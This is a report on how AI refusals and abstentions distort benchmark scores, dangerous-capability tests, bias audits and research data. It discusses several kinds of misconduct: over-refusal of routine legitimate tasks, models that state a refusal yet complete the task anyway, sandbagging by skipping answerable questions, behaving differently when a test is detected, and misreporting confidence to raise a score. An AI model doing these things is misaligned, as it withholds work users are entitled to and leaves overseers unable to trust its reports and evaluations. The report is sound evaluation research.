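Zong and colleagues also tried a simpler method: ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the top ones. At the same coverage of 56%, this cut GPT-5 mini's error rate to 32.3%, compared with 35.5% for the full prompt. The full prompt did better for Gemini and a small Llama model. But setting the threshold outside the model requires someone to calibrate the confidence scores first. When *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* calibrated them on one set of questions and applied them to another, the outside threshold did worse at 75% than just offering the models the words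 "I abstain".

### Scoring the whole spread of belief

Another approach is to look at the probabilities a model gives to all the possible answers, rather than only the reply it settles on. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice questions that include "I don't know" as an option. In its default form, it is

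score = (probability of the right answer − total probability of the wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The score runs from −1 for complete confidence in wrong answers to 1 for complete confidence in the right one. Complete confidence in "I don't know" gives 0.

Burns compares two models that each give the right answer a 40% probability. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", for a score of (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or about −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", for a score of (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or about 0.12. Both would count as correct under ordinary accuracy, since the right answer was the most likely choice in each case. The new score favours the second model, which puts most of its remaining probability on "I don't know" rather than on wrong answers.

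Burns computed the score for six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Every model's average score across the benchmarks was below zero, so a model that put all its probability on "I don't know" would have ranked first with a score of zero.

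The score also rewards a model for misreporting its confidence. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to one option and 40% to another. If it reports those figures, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it reports 100% for the first option, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. A model trained to maximise the score would end up reporting either certainty or complete ignorance, switching between them at 50%, the same threshold as under an ordinary penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

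Burns accepts that the measure is not a proper scoring rule, because a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting true probabilities. The measure is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour, particularly by penalising confident errors more than admitted doubt. That makes it more useful for examining a model that hasn't trained on it than as a training target. It also requires the probability of every option, which isn't available from many commercial models.

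### Blanks that don't depend on the score

All of these schemes assume that the model is trying to get a high score. If it is, and it can judge its own confidence well, a penalty gives it a reason to leave a question blank only when it is likely to be wrong. Policy refusals don't work this way, because they respond to a question's subject. A filter that blocks virology questions will block them whatever the penalty is and however sure the model would have been.

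At a penalty of 3, Model A scores 80 points whether its 600 blanks are abstentions or refusals in its best subjects, so an evaluator cannot tell which they are from the score. If they are abstentions, answering them would have lost 1,080 points, with 180 right answers and 420 wrong ones. If they are refusals, answering them would have added 360 points, with 540 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Model A would then have scored 440, more than twice Model B's best score at that penalty.

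Under the same payoffs, a model that prefers a low score would have reason to skip questions it can probably answer correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that is 95% sure of its answer gives up an expected 0.8 points by leaving the question blank. The blank scores zero, just as an honest "I don't know" does, and the test instructions allow abstaining.

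## How do refusals distort tests of dangerous capabilities?

Tests of dangerous capabilities cover the subjects that developers most want their models to avoid, so refusals are concentrated on the questions evaluators most need answered. A low score may therefore show only that the model refused to answer.

### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The provider's filter for biological content was off throughout, so any refusals came from the model itself. The later checkpoint took four written tests:

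| Test | Subject | Score | Refused | Models that did better on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
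| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a few experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 (each refused about 16%) |

The checkpoint also outscored the human experts who took these tests, apart from one who had answered only two questions on World Class Bio.

Every model that beat the new checkpoint had refused a larger share of the test than it did. SecureBio compared the models on "refusal-corrected" scores, which measure accuracy only on the questions a model answered. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 Pro got 63.2%, GPT-5.4 57.2% and GPT-5.2 56.2%. Counting their refusals as failures would lower these scores to about 53%, 48% and 47%. The checkpoint would then be roughly level with GPT-5.2 Pro and ahead of the other two, instead of behind all three.

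SecureBio marks high refusal rates on its charts. A model appears as a semi-transparent point if it refused more than a quarter of a test, and on the pathogen test it also gets a warning sign if it refused more than 90%.

### A high score on a tenth of a test

Opus 4's lead on the pathogen test is based on fewer than a tenth of the questions, so it is weak evidence of how the model would compare if it answered them all. Suppose a model answers 10 of a test's 100 questions and gets 8 right. Its accuracy on the other 90 could still be low or high, depending on which questions its safeguards blocked. If they let through only the more routine questions, the model might get 30% of the rest right, for an accuracy of 35% on the full test. If they blocked the most hazardous questions, and those were no harder than the ones it answered, it might get 80% of them right too.

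With so few answers, luck also affects the score. A model that would get 60% of such questions right has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least 8 out of 10.

The score therefore doesn't prove that the model is highly capable, and neither the 90 refusals nor an overall accuracy of 8% shows that it is weak.

GPT-5.4's result on the same test is easier to interpret because it answered 65% of the questions. If it got 46 of every 65 answered questions right, or 71%, it would need to get 19 of every 35 unanswered questions right to match the new checkpoint on the full test. That is quite plausible given how well it did on the rest, but it is still a guess.

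### Refusals that still deliver

SecureBio also had the checkpoint carry out tasks with software tools. One set, ABC-Bench, has three biosecurity tasks, and another, ABLE, has nine tasks that use specialised biology models. On one ABC-Bench task, the checkpoint partly or completely refused 23% of the time. Even in those cases, it typically submitted a partly correct answer.

In the ABLE runs, the checkpoint often said it couldn't help, suggested a safer alternative and then worked on that alternative, sometimes producing material that met the criteria for the original task. In some runs it stated a refusal but kept using its tools until it had finished part or all of the task. On one of the nine tasks, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks.

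On several tasks, the average score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, so some runs with a refusal must have scored above zero. If every run with a refusal had scored zero, a model that refused in 80% of its runs could have averaged at most 20%.

SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes every run with a stated refusal, even if the model then completes the task. Suppose a model refuses in eight of ten runs but still completes the task in six of those eight, and succeeds in one of the other two. Its refusal-corrected score is 50%, or 10% if refusals count as failures, but a user would have received a completed task in seven of the ten runs. For a safety test, the evaluator needs to grade what the model delivered in every run and record separately whether it refused.

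Hedging causes the same problem. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 75 biology prompts and found no genuine refusals. On all 22 prompts closest to hazardous subjects, the model hedged but partly engaged with the request. A benchmark that counts hedging as refusal would rate this model as safe. A bug in the first round of grading had also wrongly labeled 29 of the 75 replies as refusals.

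When a filter stops a model partway through an answer, evaluators can easily lose the part already written. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* advises discarding any partial output from a refused request. That makes sense for a product, where half an answer may mislead the user, but a capability test that does the same loses evidence of what the model was about to do.

### Blocks on harmless tests

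Refusals can ruin a test even when nothing in it is dangerous. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, tested 25 models on logic puzzles hidden in fictional records such as letters, receipts and the backs of old photographs. The model must work out a set of facts and then take the action that the record's rules require. Its F1 score for the facts runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model gets facts wrong or misses them.

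A provider filter blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts, and one more failed for technical reasons. The remaining 14 answers scored between 0.91 and 1.00, and several were for some of the hardest puzzles in the set. These were good answers, since copying out the facts stated in the record scores 0.737. But with every missing answer counted as zero, Fable 5.1 scored 0.023 overall and came last.

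Dividing the same marks by the 14 puzzles Fable 5.1 answered, instead of all 600, gives about 0.99. This is higher than the 0.966 scored by the leader, GPT-6 Sol, which answered all 600. On a stricter measure, which requires every fact and the final action to be right, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of its 14 answers, or 71%. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had higher success rates on the puzzles they answered. Fable 5.1 could therefore rank first, third or last, depending on the metric and how blanks are treated.

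Whether the filter blocked a puzzle depended on its presentation as well as its content. The filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on all 120 puzzles written in formal notation, but on only 56 (about 12%) of the 480 written as prose. The two groups contain matching versions of the same puzzles, so the difference can't be due to one group having more dangerous content. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600.

Eisner reports the scores of heavily blocked models as lower bounds, reasoning that a benchmark that counts refusals as failures partly measures the filter.

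Medical exams show a similar pattern. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 eight biomedical tests and scored it against fixed answer keys. Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a test in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Its accuracy across all questions was 79.7%, well below the 94% to 96% of the three other models, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was 96.6%.

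Most of the refused MedQA questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 refused 222 questions and answered another 36 incorrectly. All three other models correctly answered the same 215 of these 258 questions. Even if those 215 included all 36 that Fable 5 got wrong, every other model correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 it refused. Basic science made up 92% of the refused questions and 45% of the answered ones.

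On RareBench, which tests whether models can diagnose rare diseases from lists of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. It put the right diagnosis first in 0.36% of all cases, while the other models did so in 21% to 28%. Taken at face value, this score would suggest that Fable 5 can barely diagnose rare diseases.

### What the filters react to

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals on 61 routine, legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard concealed in the attached data. Sixteen combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

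Provider filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. The blocked tasks never reached the model, so the 4% understates how often it declines. It declined about 7% of the tasks it received. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge the routine tasks instead of doing them, the filter again blocked 40% in one harness, and the model rejected another 20%, or a third of those it received.

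Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to surface wording, such as "pathogen", rather than to the biology of a task. They cite the correlation between refusal rates on the two sets of tasks (0.91, where 1 is perfect). That alone is weak evidence, since the rates would also be correlated if some providers were simply stricter than others. The higher refusal rates on routine tasks are stronger evidence, because those tasks contained more of the obvious keywords, while the real hazards lay in the data files.

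A high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, and it also leaves gaps in capability data. As a check, *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 15 prompts with no defensive or medical purpose, which a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. It keeps them separate from its main set of 141 prompts, which includes legitimate research. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

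Even filters that usually catch the right requests can distort a score. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on 100 harmless stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign items. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the benign items. If an evaluator drops these refusals, the balanced set of 200 shrinks to 111 items, 74% of them benign. A model asked to tell the two kinds apart could then score 74% by calling every item benign, compared with 50% on the full set.

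Filters also change over time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' refusal scores shifted from day to day, and SecureBio took this as evidence that companies were adjusting the safeguards around them. Two capability scores for the same model may therefore differ because the tests were run on different days. Scores for two different models may also differ because the filter was on for only one of them. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but only GPT-5.4 was tested with a filter, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave after release.

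### Three ways to count a refusal

Recent evaluations count refusals in three ways: as failures, as questions to drop from the denominator, or as runs to repeat.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) counts refusals as failures. Each model attempted 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark three times, for 117 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, far below the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at 79.5%. But Sol refused 106 runs, and its score amounts to 11 successes, so it succeeded every time it didn't refuse. Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored 0%. The researchers attribute that score to the policy filter and don't treat it as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

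Sol scored 87.2% when Kassianik and colleagues retested it after their account had passed an OpenAI verification scheme. Other conditions may have changed between runs, and Luna's score fell to 72.6% over the same period. Still, Sol's first score was clearly a poor measure of what it could do.

Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) exclude refusals from the denominator when scoring models on *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, a set of 100 tasks that test whether a model can analyse genetic data to track disease outbreaks. LatchBio, where several of the researchers work, has defended the same approach for another benchmark, arguing that a model can show its capability only on the questions it attempts, and that scoring refusals as failures would penalise the model for its safeguards.

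Excluding refusals from the score means that models are no longer graded on the same tasks. Refusal rates ranged from zero to nearly a third, and OpenAI's models refused 27% to 29% of the tasks in one harness but 8% to 9% in another. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tied for first place, each getting 50.2% of its gradable attempts correct. Anthropic's models refused between 18% and 31% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 refused 8% or 9% in the harness where it tied. Counting refusals as failures would put Opus 4.8 at roughly 35% to 41% and GPT-5.5 at about 46%. Bhasin and colleagues also warn that a model could raise its score by declining the tasks it was most likely to fail, though they saw no sign of this in the models they tested.

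When a model refused, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran the same input again instead of counting the refusal as a capability failure. Their benchmark, *PentestEval*, covers the stages of a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. They recorded only six refusals in 648 runs. Rerunning keeps every question in the test and works well when refusals are rare and sporadic, but it would help little with a filter that blocks the same request every time.

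Rewording the request can recover some answers, but it also changes which questions get answered. Okonkwo and colleagues used a more neutral prompt to retry the 1,115 RareBench cases that Fable 5 had refused, and it answered 104. It put the right diagnosis first in 39.4% of those, which was higher than the other models' scores on the full test. The researchers warn against concluding from this that Fable 5 outperforms the others, because the 104 cases were not a representative sample.

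The choice between the first two conventions can move a score from one end of the scale to the other:

| Model and test | Refused or blocked | Counted as failures | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, MedQA | 222 of 1,273 | 79.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cybench (first run) | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Fable 5.1, EnigmaForge | 585 of 600 | 0.023 | about 0.99 |
| Fable 5, Cybench | 117 of 117 | 0% | No score |

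Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and Model A from the earlier example takes the test. If its 600 blanks count as failures, it scores 32% and looks safe, but excluding the blanks raises its score to 80%, which would trigger the stronger safeguards.

If the model refused questions in its best subjects, its full-answer accuracy is 86%, and counting the refusals as failures would let a dangerous model through. Dropping them gives the right verdict, but only because the model is also strong on the questions it refused. If it could answer only 20% of those correctly, its full-answer accuracy would be 44%, and its 80% accuracy on the questions it answered would be a false alarm.

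A falsely reassuring score is worse than a false alarm because it may leave a capable model with too few precautions, while a false alarm leads to precautions the model doesn't need. SecureBio could test a helpful-only version or turn the filters off. A safety evaluator who can't do either shouldn't treat the 32% as an upper limit on what the model can do.

### When a weaker model answers

With fallback, another model answers requests that the original model refuses, as when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5. Under the default setting Anthropic describes, the substitute depends on the original model and the kind of risk, and some requests get no substitute. Okonkwo and colleagues checked all 1,945 refusals in their study and found no sign that another model had answered, as one would expect if they hadn't turned fallback on.

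Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 with the default setting, which passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. These substitutes produced about 4% of the output across its index. Artificial Analysis reported 8% for Fable 5, but that figure counts tasks rather than text, so the two can't be compared. The company's AA-Omniscience leaderboard marks such results "Default Fallback". Scores with that label measure the main model, the filter and the substitutes together, which is the service a customer would get.

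A small change in an overall score can hide a large effect of refusals in the subjects that matter most for safety. In the Vals AI tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its overall index by about 0.2 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond by almost 38 points.

Some evaluators report results for diverted tasks separately. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone, which suggests that the diverted tasks were no harder than the others and that the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% reflects the weaker model. But the switch could come in the middle of a task, so Fable 5's early work may have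 raised the 17.6%. The separate results also don't show how Fable 5 would have done on the diverted tasks by itself.

Evaluators need to take care when separating the models' work. According to Anthropic, the response names the model that produced it, and a marker shows where one model handed over to another. But once a conversation has switched to the substitute, later requests may go straight to that model for about an hour without a new marker, so an evaluator who counted only markers would miss them. If the filter interrupts a streamed answer, the substitute may continue from the text already written, so that one answer comes from two models. If the substitute is overloaded, the evaluator gets the original refusal, so a score can depend on how busy the servers were.

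On a test of dangerous knowledge, the substitute may answer most of the questions. Suppose a weaker model answers all 600 questions that Model A left blank. If it gets 25% of them right, the combined score is 47%, just under the 50% threshold. If it gets 40% right, the combined score is 56%, and the verdict changes even though Model A's ability is the same.

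## When do refusals hide bias and other harms?

A refusal usually makes a model look better on a test of bias or safety, whereas counting it as a failure on a capability test makes the model look weaker than it is. Bias and safety evaluators search replies for harmful content, such as stereotypes or dangerous instructions, and "I can't help with that" contains none. Some evaluators therefore count refusals as passes, and others drop them before scoring. Both practices can hide a bias that would show if the model answered. They can also hide that the model refuses requests about one group of people more often than requests about another.

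### Refusals that pass as fairness

*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi et al., 2025) argues that fairness tests often treat a refusal as a good result. It cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 declined to choose on 98% of the questions in BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of social bias. A good score on that test would reveal very little about how the model chooses between people when it does choose.

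To see what refusals were hiding, the researchers wrote 4,800 questions that each ask a model to pick one group out of ten. For example, a question might list ten nationalities and ask which is most likely to be a strong job candidate, or which is most likely to be a healthcare scammer. They asked ten open models these questions, first normally and then after altering the models' internal activity to make refusals less likely. One model, Qwen-14B, gave a usable answer to 13% of the questions before the change and 94% after it. The 94% is generous because it counts a question as answered if any one of several attempts gave a usable answer.

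A model with no preference would pick each group about 10% of the time. With refusals reduced, Llama 3.1 8B chose "American" as the strong job candidate about 91% of the time and "Black" as the prisoner likely to reoffend about 56% of the time. All ten models strayed from an even split more than chance would explain.

These percentages don't measure how strong a preference is, because a model that has to name one group may name the same one nearly every time even if it leans only slightly towards it. The alteration could also have added some bias. Himelstein and colleagues compared one model's BBQ scores before and after the alteration and found little change. But refusals on ambiguous questions had fallen only from 73% to 69%, so little change was to be expected. When they removed the "unknown" option from BBQ, the altered model refused 37% of the time and showed more extreme biases. Some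 of that bias may have existed before the alteration, and some may come from forcing the model to choose on questions that have no good answer.

The main objection is that refusing is often right. A question about which religion a terrorist is most likely to follow gives the model no good reason to pick one, and a user who gets a refusal has not been given a stereotype. A pass is a fair score if the evaluator wants to know how the product behaves when asked directly. But a pass is much weaker evidence about tasks the model doesn't refuse, such as ranking job applicants. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that the hidden preferences might also affect everyday replies, but their experiment did not test this.

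### Unequal refusal as the harm

A model's refusals can treat people unequally overall even when each one is polite and free of stereotypes. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in responses to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about the person in everyday situations, such as renting them a room. The other asked what action to take in situations such as providing housing assistance or assigning tasks at work. Three small open models produced 360 responses to each set.

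Gemma 3 and Mistral refused nothing. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel? | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What action should be taken? | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

An auditor who followed the common practice of dropping refusals would have scored only two of Llama's 60 replies about action towards North Koreans and left the other 58 out of the report.

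The obvious fix is to leave the refusals in, which Kashif and colleagues tried with seven scoring instruments. Two were lists of loaded or hurtful words, one was a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four were language models that judged whether a reply was biased. For four of the seven instruments, the table shows the ratio of bias measured in replies about North Koreans to bias measured in replies about Americans. A ratio above 1 means more bias in the replies about North Koreans.

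| Instrument | Feelings, refusals dropped | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals dropped | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | No replies flagged | No replies flagged |

Including the refusals made the replies about North Koreans look less biased relative to those about Americans on Bias-Lexicon and two of the judges, even though the model had refused far more of the North Korean prompts. The exact ratios are uncertain, especially for the Mistral judge, whose ratio of 4.96 has a 95% interval from 2.35 to 16.17. The other three instruments were uninformative because the toxicity classifier flagged none of the refusals and the two Gemma judges flagged most replies of any kind.

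HurtLex is only an apparent exception, because its ratio rose by accident. Its list of hurtful words includes "can", and the software split "I can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal counted as hurtful. With "can" removed from the list, the ratios including refusals were 0.77 and 0.97.

### Why the gap disappears

The other ratios fall because counting refusals as unbiased lowers the bias rate more for the group with more refusals. Suppose a model gets 100 prompts about each of two groups. It answers 40 about the first group and 80 about the second, and 20 of the answers about each group are biased. Among the answers, the bias rate is 50% for the first group and 25% for the second, a ratio of 2. If refusals are included and counted as unbiased, the rate is 20% for both groups and the ratio is 1. The first group got fewer answers and a larger share of them were biased, but these two problems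 cancel out in the score.

If an instrument never flags a refusal, then

ratio with refusals = ratio without refusals × (coverage for the first group ÷ coverage for the second)

In the feelings set, the three models together answered 137 of 180 North Korean prompts and 160 of 180 American ones, so including refusals should multiply each ratio by about 0.86. The Llama judge's ratio should then fall from 2.38 to 2.04, and it actually fell to 2.03. The match isn't exact because the estimate assumes that no refusals are flagged, and the judge flagged nine of the 63 in that set.

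The gap shows up only when someone counts the refusals for each group and compares the totals. A better judge would still miss it if it read one reply at a time, because "I can't assist with that request" is the same sentence whether the prompt was about an American or a North Korean. Combining several instruments doesn't help either if each reads only one reply at a time. The Llama judge came closest to detecting the gap. It flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in ten of those it gave the refusal itself as the harm, describing it as unequal service, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans.

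### The two-channel audit

Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in the replies the model completed. This method counts every refusal without scoring its text. It therefore avoids the noise produced by scoring two-word replies, such as HurtLex's reaction to "can", which is a reasonable argument for dropping refusals.

Replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer should be counted separately from refusals. In the feelings set, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans began with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is an AI, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. If an auditor counted those answers as refusals, the total would rise from 20 to 48 for Americans and from 43 to 51 for North Koreans, nearly eliminating the gap.

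The refusal count can also be wrong for trivial reasons. Kashif and colleagues found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but their original search matched only straight apostrophes. It missed 20 of Llama's refusals on the North Korean action prompts because they used curly ones. If the researchers had not caught this, the ratio for that set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

An auditor can compare refusal rates without first deciding whether each refusal was justified. Even if a model should decline to say how it would feel about a neighbour with a mental illness, that applies equally to every nationality, so it can't explain why the model declined twice as often for one of them. North Korea is an awkward test case, though. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may have been reacting to sanctions rather than showing prejudice against North Koreans.

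The evidence is also narrow. All the refusals came from one model with eight billion parameters, run in compressed form, on prompts designed to bring out bias. The study shows that an audit can miss a large gap in refusals, but not how common such gaps are or whether the leading models have them. For wider evidence, Kashif and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one in which Llama 2 refused harmless prompts involving Muslim-associated names far more often than those involving White-associated names.

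### When the less-refused group is worse off

When a request is harmful, a low refusal rate is the problem. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for demeaning or discriminatory text. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, which should have refused every one.

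The models refused to write abuse more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish, Muslim or transgender, and less often when it was American, Canadian, French, Taoist or male. Some models were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, whose refusals did not differ significantly by gender. On the whole, the models refused most often when the target belonged to a group that has historically faced discrimination.

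A higher refusal rate for one group can therefore mean worse service if the requests are ordinary, or better protection if they are harmful. An auditor who mixed the two kinds of request could find equal overall refusal rates for two groups even if one got less help and less protection. For example, suppose half the test requests about each group are ordinary and half are harmful. If a model refused 40% of the ordinary requests and 60% of the harmful ones about one group, and 10% and 90% about the other, its overall refusal rate would be 50% for both.

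Khorramrouz and Levy also recorded partial refusals, in which the model objected to a request and then carried it out. One reply contained a disclaimer that it was not meant to perpetuate stereotypes about Canadians, followed by an argument that they may struggle to make tough decisions. Counting this reply as a refusal would score the model as protecting Canadians, even though the reply insulted them.

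### Refusing a lot and refusing the right things

*RefusalBench* measures how well models tell risky requests from harmless ones. Its main prompts come in 47 sets of three, each set built around one protein-design task. Only the target changes: an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and one from a more tightly controlled pathogen or toxin in the dual-use version. The benchmark's discrimination index, known in statistics as Youden's J, is

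share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

The index runs from −1 to 1. A model that refuses everything gets zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. These are some of the results from May 2026, when the researchers tested 19 models:

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
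| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished between the benign and dual-use versions of prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh for refusals but had the highest index. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals fell on the benign and borderline ones and are not evidence of improved safety.

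The index treats refusing a benign prompt as exactly as bad as answering a dual-use one, which is itself a judgement. Opus 4.5 refused more prompts of both kinds than Grok 4.20 did, by 18.3 percentage points for dual-use prompts and 29.9 for benign ones. Anyone who thinks answering a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one should therefore rank Opus 4.5 higher.

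The index also assumes that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, although they describe legitimate research. *RefusalBench* therefore also reports a version that uses 15 plainly harmful prompts instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's index rises from 0.13 to 0.92, because it refused 96% of the harmful prompts, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. Gemini seems to detect openly harmful requests but to react little to a dangerous target in an ordinary request, and GPT-5.4 Mini seems to do the opposite.

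Both versions leave out partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts, usually with caveats or omissions, and the index counts all of these replies as not refused. Some may have included the dangerous details, but the researchers have not yet graded the content, so nobody knows how much useful help the replies gave.

### When missing answers distort research

Non-answers can cause a different kind of harm when researchers use a model to gather data about people. Studies of voting, hiring or citations often infer race from names because the records don't include it. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested this method on North Carolina voters, who do report their race when they register.

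Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5% of the voters, but 89.3% of its labels were correct, the highest accuracy of any tool in the test. Pyethnicity, a conventional program trained on voter files, labelled every voter and was right 78.5% of the time. When Pipal and colleagues matched Haiku's coverage by keeping only the half of pyethnicity's labels with the highest confidence, 94.1% were correct. On the voters Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than Haiku.

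Haiku also left voters in some groups unlabelled more often than others. It labelled 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 33% of White voters and 25% of Black voters. Someone who relied on its labels would have concluded that the sample was 9.7% Black, when the true figure was 25%. The share of voters it labelled also depended heavily on the request. In a trial with 200 names, Haiku labelled just 1% of them after one rewording. In another trial, adding each voter's county, which ought to make the task easier, cut the share labelled from 54% to 31%.

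Pipal and colleagues then used the labels to estimate the difference in average age between White and Black voters, the kind of estimate a researcher might publish. Because they knew every voter's real race, they could separate the effect of missing labels from that of wrong ones.

| Voters included | Source of race | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | Self-report | 4.3 years |
| Only those Haiku labelled | Self-report | 8.7 years |
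| Only those Haiku labelled | Haiku | 10.3 years |

Haiku's labels overstated the gap by 6.0 years, of which 4.4 came from selection and 1.6 from misclassification. Selection alone doubled the gap, so even a model that was right about every voter it labelled could have produced a badly wrong estimate.

Almost all of the selection came from abstentions ("Unknown" answers) rather than refusals. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out made Black voters seem younger than they are. The Black voters it explicitly refused to classify averaged 47.5. Dropping only the refused voters would have narrowed the age gap by 1.3 years, while dropping only the "Unknown" ones would have widened it by 3.4. A researcher who checked only the refusals would therefore have expected an error in the wrong direction.

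One possible explanation is that distinctive first names are more common among younger people, which would make older Black voters harder to identify by name. Pipal and colleagues couldn't confirm this, or tell whether Haiku answered "Unknown" because it was uncertain or because safety training had made it reluctant to answer. Whatever the cause, giving more weight to the Black voters Haiku labeled would not remove the error, because those voters were too young to represent the rest.

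Filling the blanks with pyethnicity's labels worked much better for this estimate, cutting the error to about a tenth of a year, but it made another estimate worse. Black voters in the sample were 52.9 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. Haiku's labels understated that gap by 19.1 points, and only about 4 of those points came from selection. With pyethnicity filling the blanks, the error grew to 26.2 points, because the names Haiku skipped were the ones pyethnicity most often got wrong.

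## Could a model decline to answer because it is being tested?

A model may refuse a question about growing a virus because of its subject, because something in the prompt resembles a safety test, or because a low score would serve some goal. All three refusals look the same in the results, but they differ in what happens after the test. A refusal triggered by the topic will probably recur in ordinary use, so the test fairly represents how the product behaves. A refusal triggered by signs of a test may disappear after release, in which case the test overstated the model's caution. Refusing in order to score low, known as sandbagging, would hide ability on the tests meant to find it.

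### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator can ask the same questions in different settings and see what changes:

| Cause of the blanks | Same questions in an ordinary setting | Same test, with no reason to score low |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Signs of a test | Refusal rate changes | Still refuses |
| Sandbagging | Answers | Answers |

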